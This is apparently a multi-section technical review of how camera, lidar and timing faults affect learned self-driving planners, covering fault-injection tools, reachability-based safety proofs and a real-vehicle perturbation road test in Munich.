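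When dirt hid a hazard, AutoVLA planned as if the road behind the dirt were clear. Of the plans that led to a collision only when dirt was present, 92% covered more distance than the plan made without dirt, by 5.4 metres on average. A second planner, Impromptu-VLA, also planned to go further when the hazard was hidden.

Qwen-Drive, the third planner, slowed down when dirt covered the hazard. Its plans were 1.1 metres shorter, and its collision rate did not rise significantly. But fog raised its collision rate by 8.7 percentage points, and at night the rate was 9 points higher with dirt over the hazard than with the same dirt elsewhere. The fog result is uncertain, because fog made no difference to either planner tested on a second set of scenes.

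A planner might fail to slow down even if its network detects a problem with the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that vision-language models could recognise corrupted images but mentioned the corruption only when prompted about it directly. They tested the models with questions about traffic scenes, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for planned paths.

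Damage to the whole image seems to cause a different kind of accident from damage to one part of it. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested policies in closed loop on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Their comparison policy tended to leave the road when low light or motion blur affected the whole image, and to hit other vehicles or objects when the fault covered only part of the camera or lidar data. They base this on watching the drives and give no counts, but it fits the earlier results. A policy needs much of the image to follow a curve, but a fault in a small patch can be enough to hide a pedestrian.

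### Brief faults and old images

Brief faults did less harm than persistent ones in the test by Guo and Song. Strong glare in all four frames raised AutoVLA's collision rate by 4.8 points. Glare in the latest frame alone left the hazard visible in the three earlier frames and raised the rate by 0.4 points, which was not significant. Plans made under brief glare covered as much extra distance as those made under persistent glare, but few of the changes led to a collision.

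Guo and Song then replaced the damaged frames with a clean image that was two seconds old. In the scenes with dirt over the hazard, this lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 15.5%, about the same as without any fault. Old images may work less well when the car is driving faster or has to rely on them for longer. In more than a third of the 691 scenes the car was standing still, and its median speed was 1.9 metres per second, so it typically moved less than 4 metres in two seconds. The test also scored a single plan, and the car never had to keep driving on old images.

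Old data appears far more dangerous in closed-loop tests. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed its planner's commands on the 220 routes of *Bench2Drive*, so each command was based on data from when the planner started computing it. Meanwhile, the simulated car kept following the previous command. The driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with 1 second. At 1 second, the planner completed fewer than 1% of the routes without an infraction. All of its inputs were late in this test, including the car's own speed, so a late camera image alone might do less damage. However, the image from a frozen camera keeps getting older.

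Ceccarelli and Secci injected 17 faults, including a black image but not a frozen one. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compares the two in closed-loop simulation, though with robot arms instead of cars.

Tests on real vehicles support this caution about open-loop results. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that faults with little effect on recorded data could still cause failures in closed-loop driving. However, closed-loop tests of recent planners are often small. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested five models under severe image noise on only ten routes. Letting the models adapt to the noisy input raised the driving score of all five. For models with several configurations, the paper reports the one with the highest score after adaptation, which may exaggerate the gain.

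### Camera faults and lidar faults

A working sensor does not automatically make up for a damaged one. In the closed-loop test by Tao and colleagues, a randomly chosen fault affected the camera, the lidar or both for the whole of each route. One policy gave camera and lidar data fixed equal weights. With a damaged camera and a working lidar, its driving score averaged 14.7, while a policy with only the damaged camera scored 18.4. With a damaged lidar and a working camera, it scored 16.2, while a policy with only the damaged lidar scored 16.8. Scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the working sensor may not have made driving worse, but there is no sign that it helped. Tao and colleagues explain that fixed weights mix the damaged data into everything the policy uses.

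Camera faults may be somewhat worse than lidar faults. TransFuser, a policy that learns to combine the two sensors, scored 32.1 with a damaged camera and 36.4 with a damaged lidar, but this gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The test also used different faults for each sensor, such as blur for the camera and missing laser returns for the lidar, so their severity is hard to compare.

Unlike a camera, lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and the lidar-only policy often drove through red lights.

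Darkness produced a similar result in the open-loop test by Liao and colleagues. They left the lidar data intact in this condition, because lidar supplies its own light, but corrupted both camera and lidar data in the other five. Darkness was still the worst condition for the version of RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar, with a collision rate of 0.25%, compared with at most 0.18% under the other faults. The simulated darkness may have been more severe than the simulated snow or rain, but the intact lidar did not make up for the lost camera information.

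### Cars that stop and never restart

In some of Ceccarelli and Secci's drives, the car failed without crashing. It correctly stopped for another vehicle, then stayed stopped until time ran out. This looks like the inertia problem from the previous section, though Ceccarelli and Secci did not test for that cause.

These stalls are the main reason the faults rank differently on the two measures. The success rate counts a stalled car as a failure, just like a crash. The collision count leaves it out, and a car that stalls early also has fewer chances to hit something. A fault that often stalls the car can therefore look harmless by collision count even if it lowers the success rate as much as a fault that causes crashes.

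A newer metric can even reward stalling. Bench2Drive's comfort score is meant to measure how smoothly a policy drives, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that across eight models it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A policy that stalled after losing its camera would therefore probably score high for comfort.

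## How do testers find the faults that cause crashes?

Testers mostly find dangerous faults by injecting faults into a simulated drive and measuring how close the car comes to a crash. There are far too many possible faults to simulate them all, so testers can choose at random, use a hazard analysis to pick risky moments, or train a statistical model to predict which faults are dangerous. For very small controllers, they can also prove that no input error below a certain size leads to a crash.

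### One run with the fault, one without

In a fault-injection test, the tester chooses the signal to corrupt, the fault model (the rule for corrupting it, such as "add 5 metres"), the start time, the duration and the driving scene. The tester runs the scene first without the fault (the "golden run") and then with it, and compares a safety margin, such as the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, across the two runs.

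The comparison is only fair if everything else stays the same. Ceccarelli and Secci used the same random seed for their repeated runs, so the other vehicles and pedestrians always started in the same places.

Testing every combination of 10 signals, 8 fault types, 100 start times and 1,000 scenes takes 8 million runs, even with only one duration and one strength for each fault. At 4.5 minutes per run, one computer would need 68 years. If two different signals can fail at the same moment, the number of runs rises to 288 million.

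### Faults anywhere in a learned driver

AVFI, a fault injector for the CARLA simulator, dates from a 2018 workshop. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested the injector on a network trained by imitation to drive from a single front camera. The network handled both perception and planning, so nearly the whole driving system was learned.

AVFI can inject four classes of fault. Data faults alter camera images, lidar scans, GPS positions or measurements such as the car's speed. Timing faults delay, drop or reorder the data passing between components. Hardware faults flip bits or hold them at a fixed value, for example in a control command. Machine-learning faults imitate hardware failures that corrupt the network's weights by adding noise to them.

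The tool reports the mission success rate, which is the share of trips the car completes in time, along with traffic violations and accidents per kilometre. It also measures the time from the fault to the first violation, which shows how much time a fallback would have to respond.

Sensor faults lowered the mission success rate overall, made it vary more, and increased violations per kilometre. Violations also rose significantly when the researchers delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds. The two-page paper plots the success rates without stating percentages.

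*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a later tool, provides exact figures for a similar kind of driver. It was used to test two systems with missing camera frames. They were PilotNet, which is NVIDIA's steering network, and a modular system with a learned perception network, a learned planner and a conventional controller. Both ran on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, includes real computing delays that a pure simulation can miss. The table gives mission success rates.

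| System and manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, lane following | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 84.6% |
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing one frame in ten hardly affected vehicle following but made nearly half of the overtaking attempts fail. The same fault can therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on the scene in which testers inject it. PilotNet only keeps to a lane, so the researchers could not test it in the hardest manoeuvre.

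### Choosing the moment by hazard analysis

Engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work backwards from accidents to the commands that could cause them. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) applied it to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane keeping.

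The testers first listed accidents, such as a rear-end collision, and the hazards that lead to them, such as following too closely. They then drew the control loop and asked when each command would be unsafe. Under STPA, a command can be unsafe if it is missing when needed, given when it should not be, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long a time. For example, accelerating is hazardous when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the time headway is already below a safe value of about 2 to 3 seconds.

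The test software corrupted the radar, camera, speed or steering-angle data only once the simulated car was in one of these dangerous situations. For comparison, the researchers injected the same faults at random times. In each of five scenarios, the car started at 60 mph behind a slower or braking vehicle. The researchers counted it as a hazard if the car followed too closely, stopped for no reason or left the lane.

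| | STPA-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Planned injections | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards as a share of faults that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards as a share of planned injections | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert to the driver | 402 | 877 |

Random injection found more hazards than guided injection in the same number of runs, because the triggering situation never came up in 1,962 guided runs. Random faults also had more time to cause harm, since they continued to the end of the run, while guided faults lasted only as long as the dangerous situation. Rubaiyat and colleagues, who call the fourth row hazard coverage, still conclude that guided injection does better.

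Whether guided timing produced more hazards than random timing depended on the fault. Corrupted lane positions caused a hazard in 539 of 600 planned runs with guided timing and in 470 with random timing. Noisy radar readings caused a hazard in 154 of 480 with guided timing and in 260 with random timing. Corrupting only the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead caused no hazards, because openpilot's cruise control relied mainly on radar.

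Little of the tested system was learned. Openpilot's vision network was not open source, so the researchers substituted a lane-marking detector built around a neural network with 10 hidden nodes and fed it recorded road images. Conventional algorithms controlled speed and steering. The 130 hazards in 200 guided runs with simulated rain are therefore weak evidence of how openpilot's real vision network, or a learned driving controller, would perform.

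### Predicting which faults matter

DriveFI, from some of the same researchers as AVFI, predicts the effect of each fault and simulates only those that look dangerous. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a safety margin called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop under its hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe when δ is positive both ahead and to the side. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

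In one of their examples, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle cuts in and reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then increases the throttle, and the car crashes. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is v² / 12, which is 93.5 metres at 33.5 m/s and 95.8 metres at 33.9 m/s. An extra 0.4 m/s therefore uses up the 2 metres. Just before the other vehicle cut in, the same increase would have left δ at nearly 18 metres.

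DriveFI predicts δ with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from those that directly influence it. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on those influences. The variables include detected objects, planned commands, the throttle, and the car's speed and heading, at three successive moments. Each follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its direct influences. The researchers estimated the weights from simulated drives with and without random faults. They included faults because normal driving produces few extreme values.

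For every frame of a golden run and every fault type, DriveFI takes four steps:

1. It sets the faulty variable to its corrupted value and deletes the arrows leading into it, because the fault now determines that value.
2. It keeps the golden-run values of all variables that the fault cannot affect.
3. It computes the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next moment.
4. It calculates the new stopping distance and δ.

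Each drive had 2,400 frames, and each frame could have any of 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. Each fault lasted one frame, so there were 98,400 possible faults per drive. At 9 minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days.

The researchers applied the method to three drives with Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In under 4 hours, DriveFI identified 561 critical faults. Simulating these took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. In several weeks of random testing, none of the 5,000 injections caused a hazard.

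A hazard was any case where the vehicle came within 1 metre of the nearest object ahead or moved more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. The paper describes 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian, but the median closest distance was 0.32 metres, so some may have been near misses.

The critical faults occurred in 68 of 7,200 frames. In these frames, the software had typically just registered a pedestrian or begun to brake. One of the three drives had no critical frames because no other vehicle was nearby in the car's lane.

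The contrast between 561 faults and none somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage. The 460 faults that caused a hazard made up about one in 640 of all possible faults in the three drives, so 5,000 random picks from the same list should have found about eight. But the random tests used a different mix of faults, including 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor running DriveAV, NVIDIA's driving software, whereas the Bayesian method set Apollo's variables to extreme values. The researchers also did not systematically simulate the faults DriveFI had dismissed, so it is unclear how many dangerous ones it missed.

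Precise timing may matter less for faults that last longer. A single bad frame rarely had any effect, because the software recalculated everything from new sensor data 7.5 times a second. Testers could cause a hazard without the Bayesian network by holding full throttle for 30 consecutive frames, or 4 seconds. A failed camera usually stays broken for longer than that.

Both Apollo and DriveAV were modular. Neural networks detected objects and, in DriveAV, drivable space. A statistical filter combined the results from different sensors, and a conventional feedback controller smoothed the commands. Throttle values and the feedback controller's input, both computed after the neural networks had run, accounted for 42% of the critical faults.

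Of these three early studies, only AVFI tested a driver trained almost end to end, and it was trained by imitation. Tests of reinforcement learning were rare at the time. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 144 papers on testing machine-learning systems and found only one that tested reinforcement learning.

### What newer tools automate

Injecting a fault is now fairly easy. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes a test campaign that used only open-source tools and required few changes to the trained driver's code. The open-source toolkit by Possenti and colleagues covers cameras, lidar and radar together. Most earlier tools handled a single sensor type, a camera-lidar pair or the whole driving system.

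FaultGene uses a language model to write tests. Given a driving scene and a description of a fault, the model writes a program that reproduces the fault's effects in the scene. Yuan and Kurdahi trained the model on 600 examples, which they had corrected until the fault visibly affected the drive without making the test useless, for example by blocking all traffic. Training raised the share of its programs for the modular system that compiled from 68% to 96%.

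Preparing tests for one fault type takes an estimated 10 minutes with FaultGene and 12 hours by hand. But 1,000 test runs take 200 hours either way, so the total time for 20 fault types falls only from 440 to 203 hours. The generated tests can also understate the danger. With 10% of frames lost, the modular system completed 62.3% of overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests and 54.6% in the hand-made ones.

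### Proving that no small error causes a crash

Simulation can reveal a crash but cannot rule one out. Reachability analysis can rule out crashes, within stated limits, because it tracks a whole range of situations at once.

Suppose the gap to the vehicle ahead is between 26 and 28 metres and is shrinking by between 0 and 1 metre per second. The distance sensor may be wrong by up to 1 metre, so the controller may receive any value from 25 to 29 metres. Verification software calculates limits on the network's output for all these inputs, for example an acceleration between −1.5 and 0.5 m/s². If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, then after 0.1 seconds the gap is between 25.9 and 28 metres and is changing at between −1.05 and +0.15 m/s.

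The software repeats this calculation from the new ranges. If the gap stays above zero for 50 steps, no crash is possible within 5 seconds from any of those starting points, however the sensor error varies within its 1-metre limit.

If the range does reach zero, however, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges include combinations that can't occur, and this excess builds up from step to step. Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces reduces the excess but requires more computation.

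*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes measurement noise in this kind of calculation. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work backwards instead, from a crash to all the states in which the worst possible error could cause it. They write the controller's input as

x̂ = x + e

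where x is the true state and e is any error within a fixed bound. They applied the method to a taxiing aircraft and a small rover.

The bound can cover any combination of noise, bias and drift whose total error stays within it. A frozen sensor's error soon exceeds it. In the earlier example of a car that brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower's distance reading stays at 27 metres, the error passes 1 metre after about 0.6 seconds. Lin and colleagues note that users can always widen the bound to include every error, but the analysis then becomes more pessimistic. If the bound is as wide as the sensor's whole range, the controller's input contains no information about the gap.

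### How large a network the proofs can handle

The calculation is now fast for car-following networks with only a few inputs. A standard test case, from the verification tool *NNV* (2020), is a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved it safe over 50 steps in 0.5 seconds, while the other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 seconds. But their proof assumes that the controller receives the exact state, so it does not cover a faulty radar.

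Other work gives guarantees with no time limit. In the cruise-control tests in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), the set of reachable states stopped growing within 200 steps, so the proof holds indefinitely. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) also gives such guarantees for straight-line highway driving.

Any such proof depends on the model of the car. *NNV* reports that its cruise-control network was much less safe with a more realistic, nonlinear model of the car than with the simple one used in training.

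Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) found in *Case Study* that a proof also depends on the model of the sensor. They tried to prove that a small racing car steering by lidar would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds in a corridor with a right-angle turn. The largest input they could handle was 41 laser rays, with a network of two 64-unit layers, whereas a full scan from their lidar had 1,081 rays. Even with 41 rays, 2 of 100 parts of the calculation did not finish within a day.

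Twelve networks that used 21 rays then drove the real car, ten times each. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were free of crashes, compared with only 76 when the surfaces were uncovered. Two networks that had passed the proof crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. Reflected laser rays had made walls look like open space, an error that the sensor model did not include.

### Why the proofs do not yet reach camera-based policies

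Verifying an image-based network by itself can be quick. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), checks took less than a second, and one network failed a requirement when the images were altered. Such a check is open-loop, meaning it only calculates limits on the network's output for a given range of images.

A closed-loop proof also has to account for every image the camera could produce from a range of positions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that there is no formula for the images a real camera produces. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to generate them, and the proof has to cover both networks.

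Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a simulated car braking for a stationary obstacle. One network estimated the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another set how hard the car braked. The researchers divided the combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells.

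| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unresolved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

No controller could have prevented most of the crashes. In about 32% of the starting states, the vehicle is too fast and too close to stop in time, even at the model's maximum braking of 7.93 m/s².

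The greyscale result clearly improves on the previous best method, which had left 38% of the cells unresolved. Practical driving policies are still far larger. The policy that Ceccarelli and Secci tested used images with 60 times as many pixels, and it had to steer through traffic as well as brake. Many modern driving models also use attention layers, which are harder to verify. In 10 GPU-hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells with a convolutional image network, but only 55 with an attention-based network of similar size and 10 with a larger one.

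The guarantee also applies only to the generated images, which represent changes in lighting and weather but not a frozen frame or a broken lens. The researchers compared these images with ones from a simulator, and there is no proof that they match what a real camera would record.

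## Do tests on recorded data predict failures on a real vehicle?

Tests on recorded data only roughly predict failures on a real vehicle. The best evidence comes from a 2026 road test with a full-size car. The camera faults that had the largest effect in tests on recorded data all made the car fail on the road, and those with the smallest effect never did. For the many faults in between, the tests on recorded data predicted the car's behavior poorly.

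### 72 perturbations, one car and one street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco of the Technical University of Munich, covers 41 perturbations (ways of damaging the data) for camera images and 31 for lidar scans. Some imitate sensor faults or weather, such as noise, blur, raindrops and missing laser beams. Others, such as zigzag lines drawn across the image, have no natural counterpart. The list does not include a frozen frame or the complete loss of a sensor.

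The researchers installed two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat. One was a small steering network modelled on NVIDIA's, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. It was trained on 150 drives to predict a steering angle from a camera image, and it did not control speed.

The other was Autoware Mini, a modular system that uses lidar. It removes the ground from each scan, groups the remaining points into objects with a geometric algorithm rather than a neural network, and plans a path around them using a map. The lidar results therefore show how perception errors spread through a driving system, but they are not direct evidence about learned driving controllers.

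The test street was 450 metres long, with three curves and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. It had no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. The car drove at 20 km/h.

The tests had three levels:

1. **Recorded data.** The researchers damaged a 128-second recording with 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. For the steering network, they measured the mean squared difference between the steering angles with and without the damage. For the lidar system, they measured the share of its original detections that survived. Both measures use the system's own output on clean data as the reference, so they show how much the output changed, not whether it was right.
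2. **The car's own computer.** They replayed recorded data on the car's hardware to time the perturbation software. A new image arrives every 33 milliseconds and a new scan every 200, so slower perturbations could not run live. This ruled out 5 camera and 11 lidar perturbations.
3. **Live driving.** They damaged the live sensor data while the car drove itself. A drive failed if the car hit something, left the road, or turned far too much or too little. It also failed if the steering swung so wildly at the start that the car could not set off.

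Two of the snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per lidar scan. For live weather tests, the researchers wrote a simpler model in which a laser point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd). If α were 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points would survive at 10 metres but 37% at 50 metres.

On the road, the researchers started each perturbation at its highest severity and tried milder versions only if the car failed. They made 119 drives, about one for each combination of perturbation and severity, so a second drive with the same setting might have ended differently.

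The camera severities come from PerturbationDrive, an open-source library of image perturbations. Three people increased each effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive, and the highest severity is just below that point (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026). The scale therefore reflects what a human can still make out, not how bad real camera faults get.

### Recorded data identified the extremes

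A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the steering network's error on recorded data and its failure rate on the road, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.64. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.61.

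They also compared the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity on each list. For the camera, none of the five with the highest mean squared error offline were among the five with the highest failure rate on the road. For lidar, two of the five were on both lists.

The camera result is less bad than it sounds, because each setting was driven only about once, so its failure rate is nearly always 0 or 100%. About half of the roughly 70 camera drives failed, so dozens of settings tie for worst, and picking a top five from them is largely arbitrary. Grouping the perturbations by their average result on recorded data gives a clearer picture. In this grouping, a perturbation counts as failed if the car failed at any severity.

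| Result on recorded data | Perturbations that failed on the road |
|---|---|
| Camera: mean squared steering error above 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Camera: error from 0.10 to 0.80 | 9 of 22 |
| Camera: error below 0.10 | 0 of 8 |
| Lidar: less than 80% of detections kept | 4 of 5 |
| Lidar: 80% to 95% kept | 9 of 10 |
| Lidar: more than 95% kept | 3 of 5 |

For the steering network, tests on recorded data correctly identified the most and least harmful perturbations, but most perturbations fell between these extremes. For the lidar system, even a very good result on recorded data did not rule out failure when driving. Six lidar perturbations made the car fail at every severity, including the mildest.

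### Why mild damage caused crashes and severe damage did not

The controller failed under one mild perturbation, a high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas from the image. The filter produced a mean squared error of 0.10, or a typical error of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. At the highest severity, the drive ended in a collision after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops produced a mean squared error of 0.80, or about 51 degrees, yet the car finished the route at the highest severity.

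One reason is that averaging hides brief steering spikes. A change in white balance never raised the mean squared error above 0.03, which corresponds to about 10 degrees, but at one moment it changed the steering angle by 61 degrees. On the recorded data, all but one of the camera perturbations caused at least one jump about this large or larger. A single spike may do no harm on a straight, empty stretch, but there is less room to correct it in a curve beside parked cars.

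The direction of the errors matters too. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, point out that errors alternating between left and right may only make the car wobble, while a steady error to one side ends in a crash. Mean squared error does not distinguish between the two. On the Munich car, an extreme contrast adjustment called histogram equalisation produced the jerkiest steering of any camera perturbation, but the car still finished. It strayed from its normal path by 1.27 metres on average, so it might have failed on a narrower street.

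Failures also depended on where the car was on the route. Most camera failures happened in five places, including the start, the central curves and a spot near the end. In one of these places, the car began to recover from turning too little but still drifted into parked cars after the bend. The crash with the high-pass filter came so late that the drive would have counted as a success on a route 5% shorter.

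Steering spikes can't explain the lidar failures, because that system has no network to produce them. In one test, the researchers added noise only to the laser points on detected objects. On recorded data, the system kept 97% of its detections, and their positions shifted by no more than 6 centimetres. On the road, the drives ended in collisions at all three noise severities.

The researchers suspect flickering detections. During live drives, they saw parked vehicles disappear from the system's output for a few scans and then reappear, which could keep the planner from settling on a path. The percentage of detections that survive does not show how the misses are spread over time. At five scans a second, a system that keeps 95% of its detections might miss a parked car in one scan every four seconds, or for a full second every 20 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 5.6 metres.

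Some of the gap may come from the test software. Adding noise to the points on objects took 115 milliseconds on average, so the system received each scan late, after the car had moved about 0.6 metres. The test on recorded data did not include this delay. The delay cannot be the whole explanation, because cutting regions out of the scan took just as long and the car still finished.

### Retraining on damaged images

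Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco then retrained the steering network on the original training images plus one damaged copy of each, with a perturbation and severity chosen at random. Both the original and retrained networks drove the full 450 metres three times in each of five conditions, this time with real disturbances.

| Condition | Original: drives finished | Original: distance covered in failed drives | Retrained: drives finished |
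|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |

The original network finished one of twelve drives in difficult conditions, and the retrained one finished all twelve. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with three drives per condition. The retrained network also drove slightly better in normal conditions, deviating from the normal path by an average of 1.02 metres, compared with 1.18 for the original.

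Some of the improvement could come from the extra training alone. The researchers did not rule this out by testing a third network with the same amount of extra training on undamaged images. Both networks had also learned to drive on the test street. The training drives were in autumn and the tests in winter, with different parked cars, but the curves and buildings were the same. The result does not show how the retrained network would drive on an unfamiliar street, at higher speed or with a dead camera.

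Simulated damage can also make a network seem more robust than it is. The original network had finished a shorter version of the route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but it failed all three drives with real raindrops on the lens.

Before the Munich road test, similar gains had come from simulators. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) retrained a network that controls steering and speed on damaged images from simulated drives. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in simulated fog and from 42% to 78% in simulated rain. They warned that such gains might not carry over to real roads. The Munich test is a first sign that the gains can carry over, at least on a familiar street.

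### Earlier comparisons of networks

Most earlier work instead examined whether recorded data can show which of several networks drives best when all sensors work. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering networks and tested them in the CARLA simulator, where an expert program controlled the throttle and brakes. The correlation between a network's mean squared steering error on recorded data and its success rate in the simulator was only 0.39 in magnitude. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

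The choice of recordings made a large difference. When the researchers also measured the error on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images resemble what the car sees after it has turned off course, so they test whether the network can recover. Changing the error measure helped less. The best alternative measure gave a correlation of 0.65 and only checked whether the network steered left, right or straight ahead as the expert did.

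That improvement did not hold up in harder tests. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 models on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km and used the driving score instead of the success rate. The same left-right-straight measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. They also tried their measure on small remote-controlled vehicles, with mostly good results, but not on a full-size car.

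Newer tests on recorded data check a planned path for collisions, departures from the road and progress, not just its distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results on NAVSIM, a benchmark of this type, with driving scores on Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight planners. For distance from the human path alone, it was −0.36 across seven planners. Because a smaller distance is better, a perfect prediction would give −1.

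Progress correlated more strongly with the driving score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so the difference may reflect its scoring as much as safety. The penalty also makes the 0.90 figure hard to apply to sensor faults, where slowing down is often the right response.

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave an early comparison on a full-size car. Its simulator turns real recordings into views from positions the recording car never visited. The researchers trained one group of policies by imitation on the original recordings and another in the simulator, where a program with exact position data supplied the correct steering. The table shows the results for the camera-based policies.

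| Test | Imitation on recordings | Training in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on daytime recordings (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.64 | 3.01 |
| Crash rate in simulated daytime driving | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| Recovery on a real Lexus from a bad starting position | 27% | 90% |

One policy had nearly five times the error of another on recorded data but drove better, both in the simulator and on the test track. The reversal was even larger for event cameras, which report only changes in brightness. When a car turns, the whole scene moves across the image, so an imitation-trained policy could infer the driver's steering from that motion rather than from the road. Its error on recordings was therefore very low, but on the track it needed 28 interventions on average, compared with 6.5 for the best simulator-trained version.

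### Simulators can disagree about the same fault

Closed-loop simulation results depend on the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran 32 perturbations from PerturbationDrive in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with a separately trained network in each. Each success rate below covers 50 drives, on ten roads at five severities. The last column gives the result of the later road test.

| Perturbation | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car | Real car |
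|---|---|---|---|
| False colours | 24% | 82% | Failed at the three highest severities |
| Snow | 30% | 96% | Finished at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 98% | Failed at the three highest severities |
| Pixelation | 96% | 98% | Failed at the highest severity |
| Histogram equalisation | 52% | 74% | Finished at the highest severity |

Neither simulator matched the road consistently. False colours were dangerous in Udacity, as they were on the road, but Udacity greatly overstated the effect of snow. Both simulators made pixelation look almost harmless. Because the networks and roads differed as well as the simulators, the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the simulators mainly to how they model the car's movement. Udacity simulates the grip of the wheels, while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly according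 to its commands.

In a later experiment, differences in the sensor data changed the driving more than differences in the car's movement did. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks and compared its behaviour with that of a simulated copy. They also tested the real car with only simulated sensor data, and with real sensor data to which they added simulated obstacles. The setup with real sensor data and simulated obstacles came closest to fully real driving.

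### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How much a fault changes the output, across thousands of frames and many faults | Whether the car recovers or the error grows |
| Replay on the car's computer | Whether the software keeps up with the sensors | How the car would drive |
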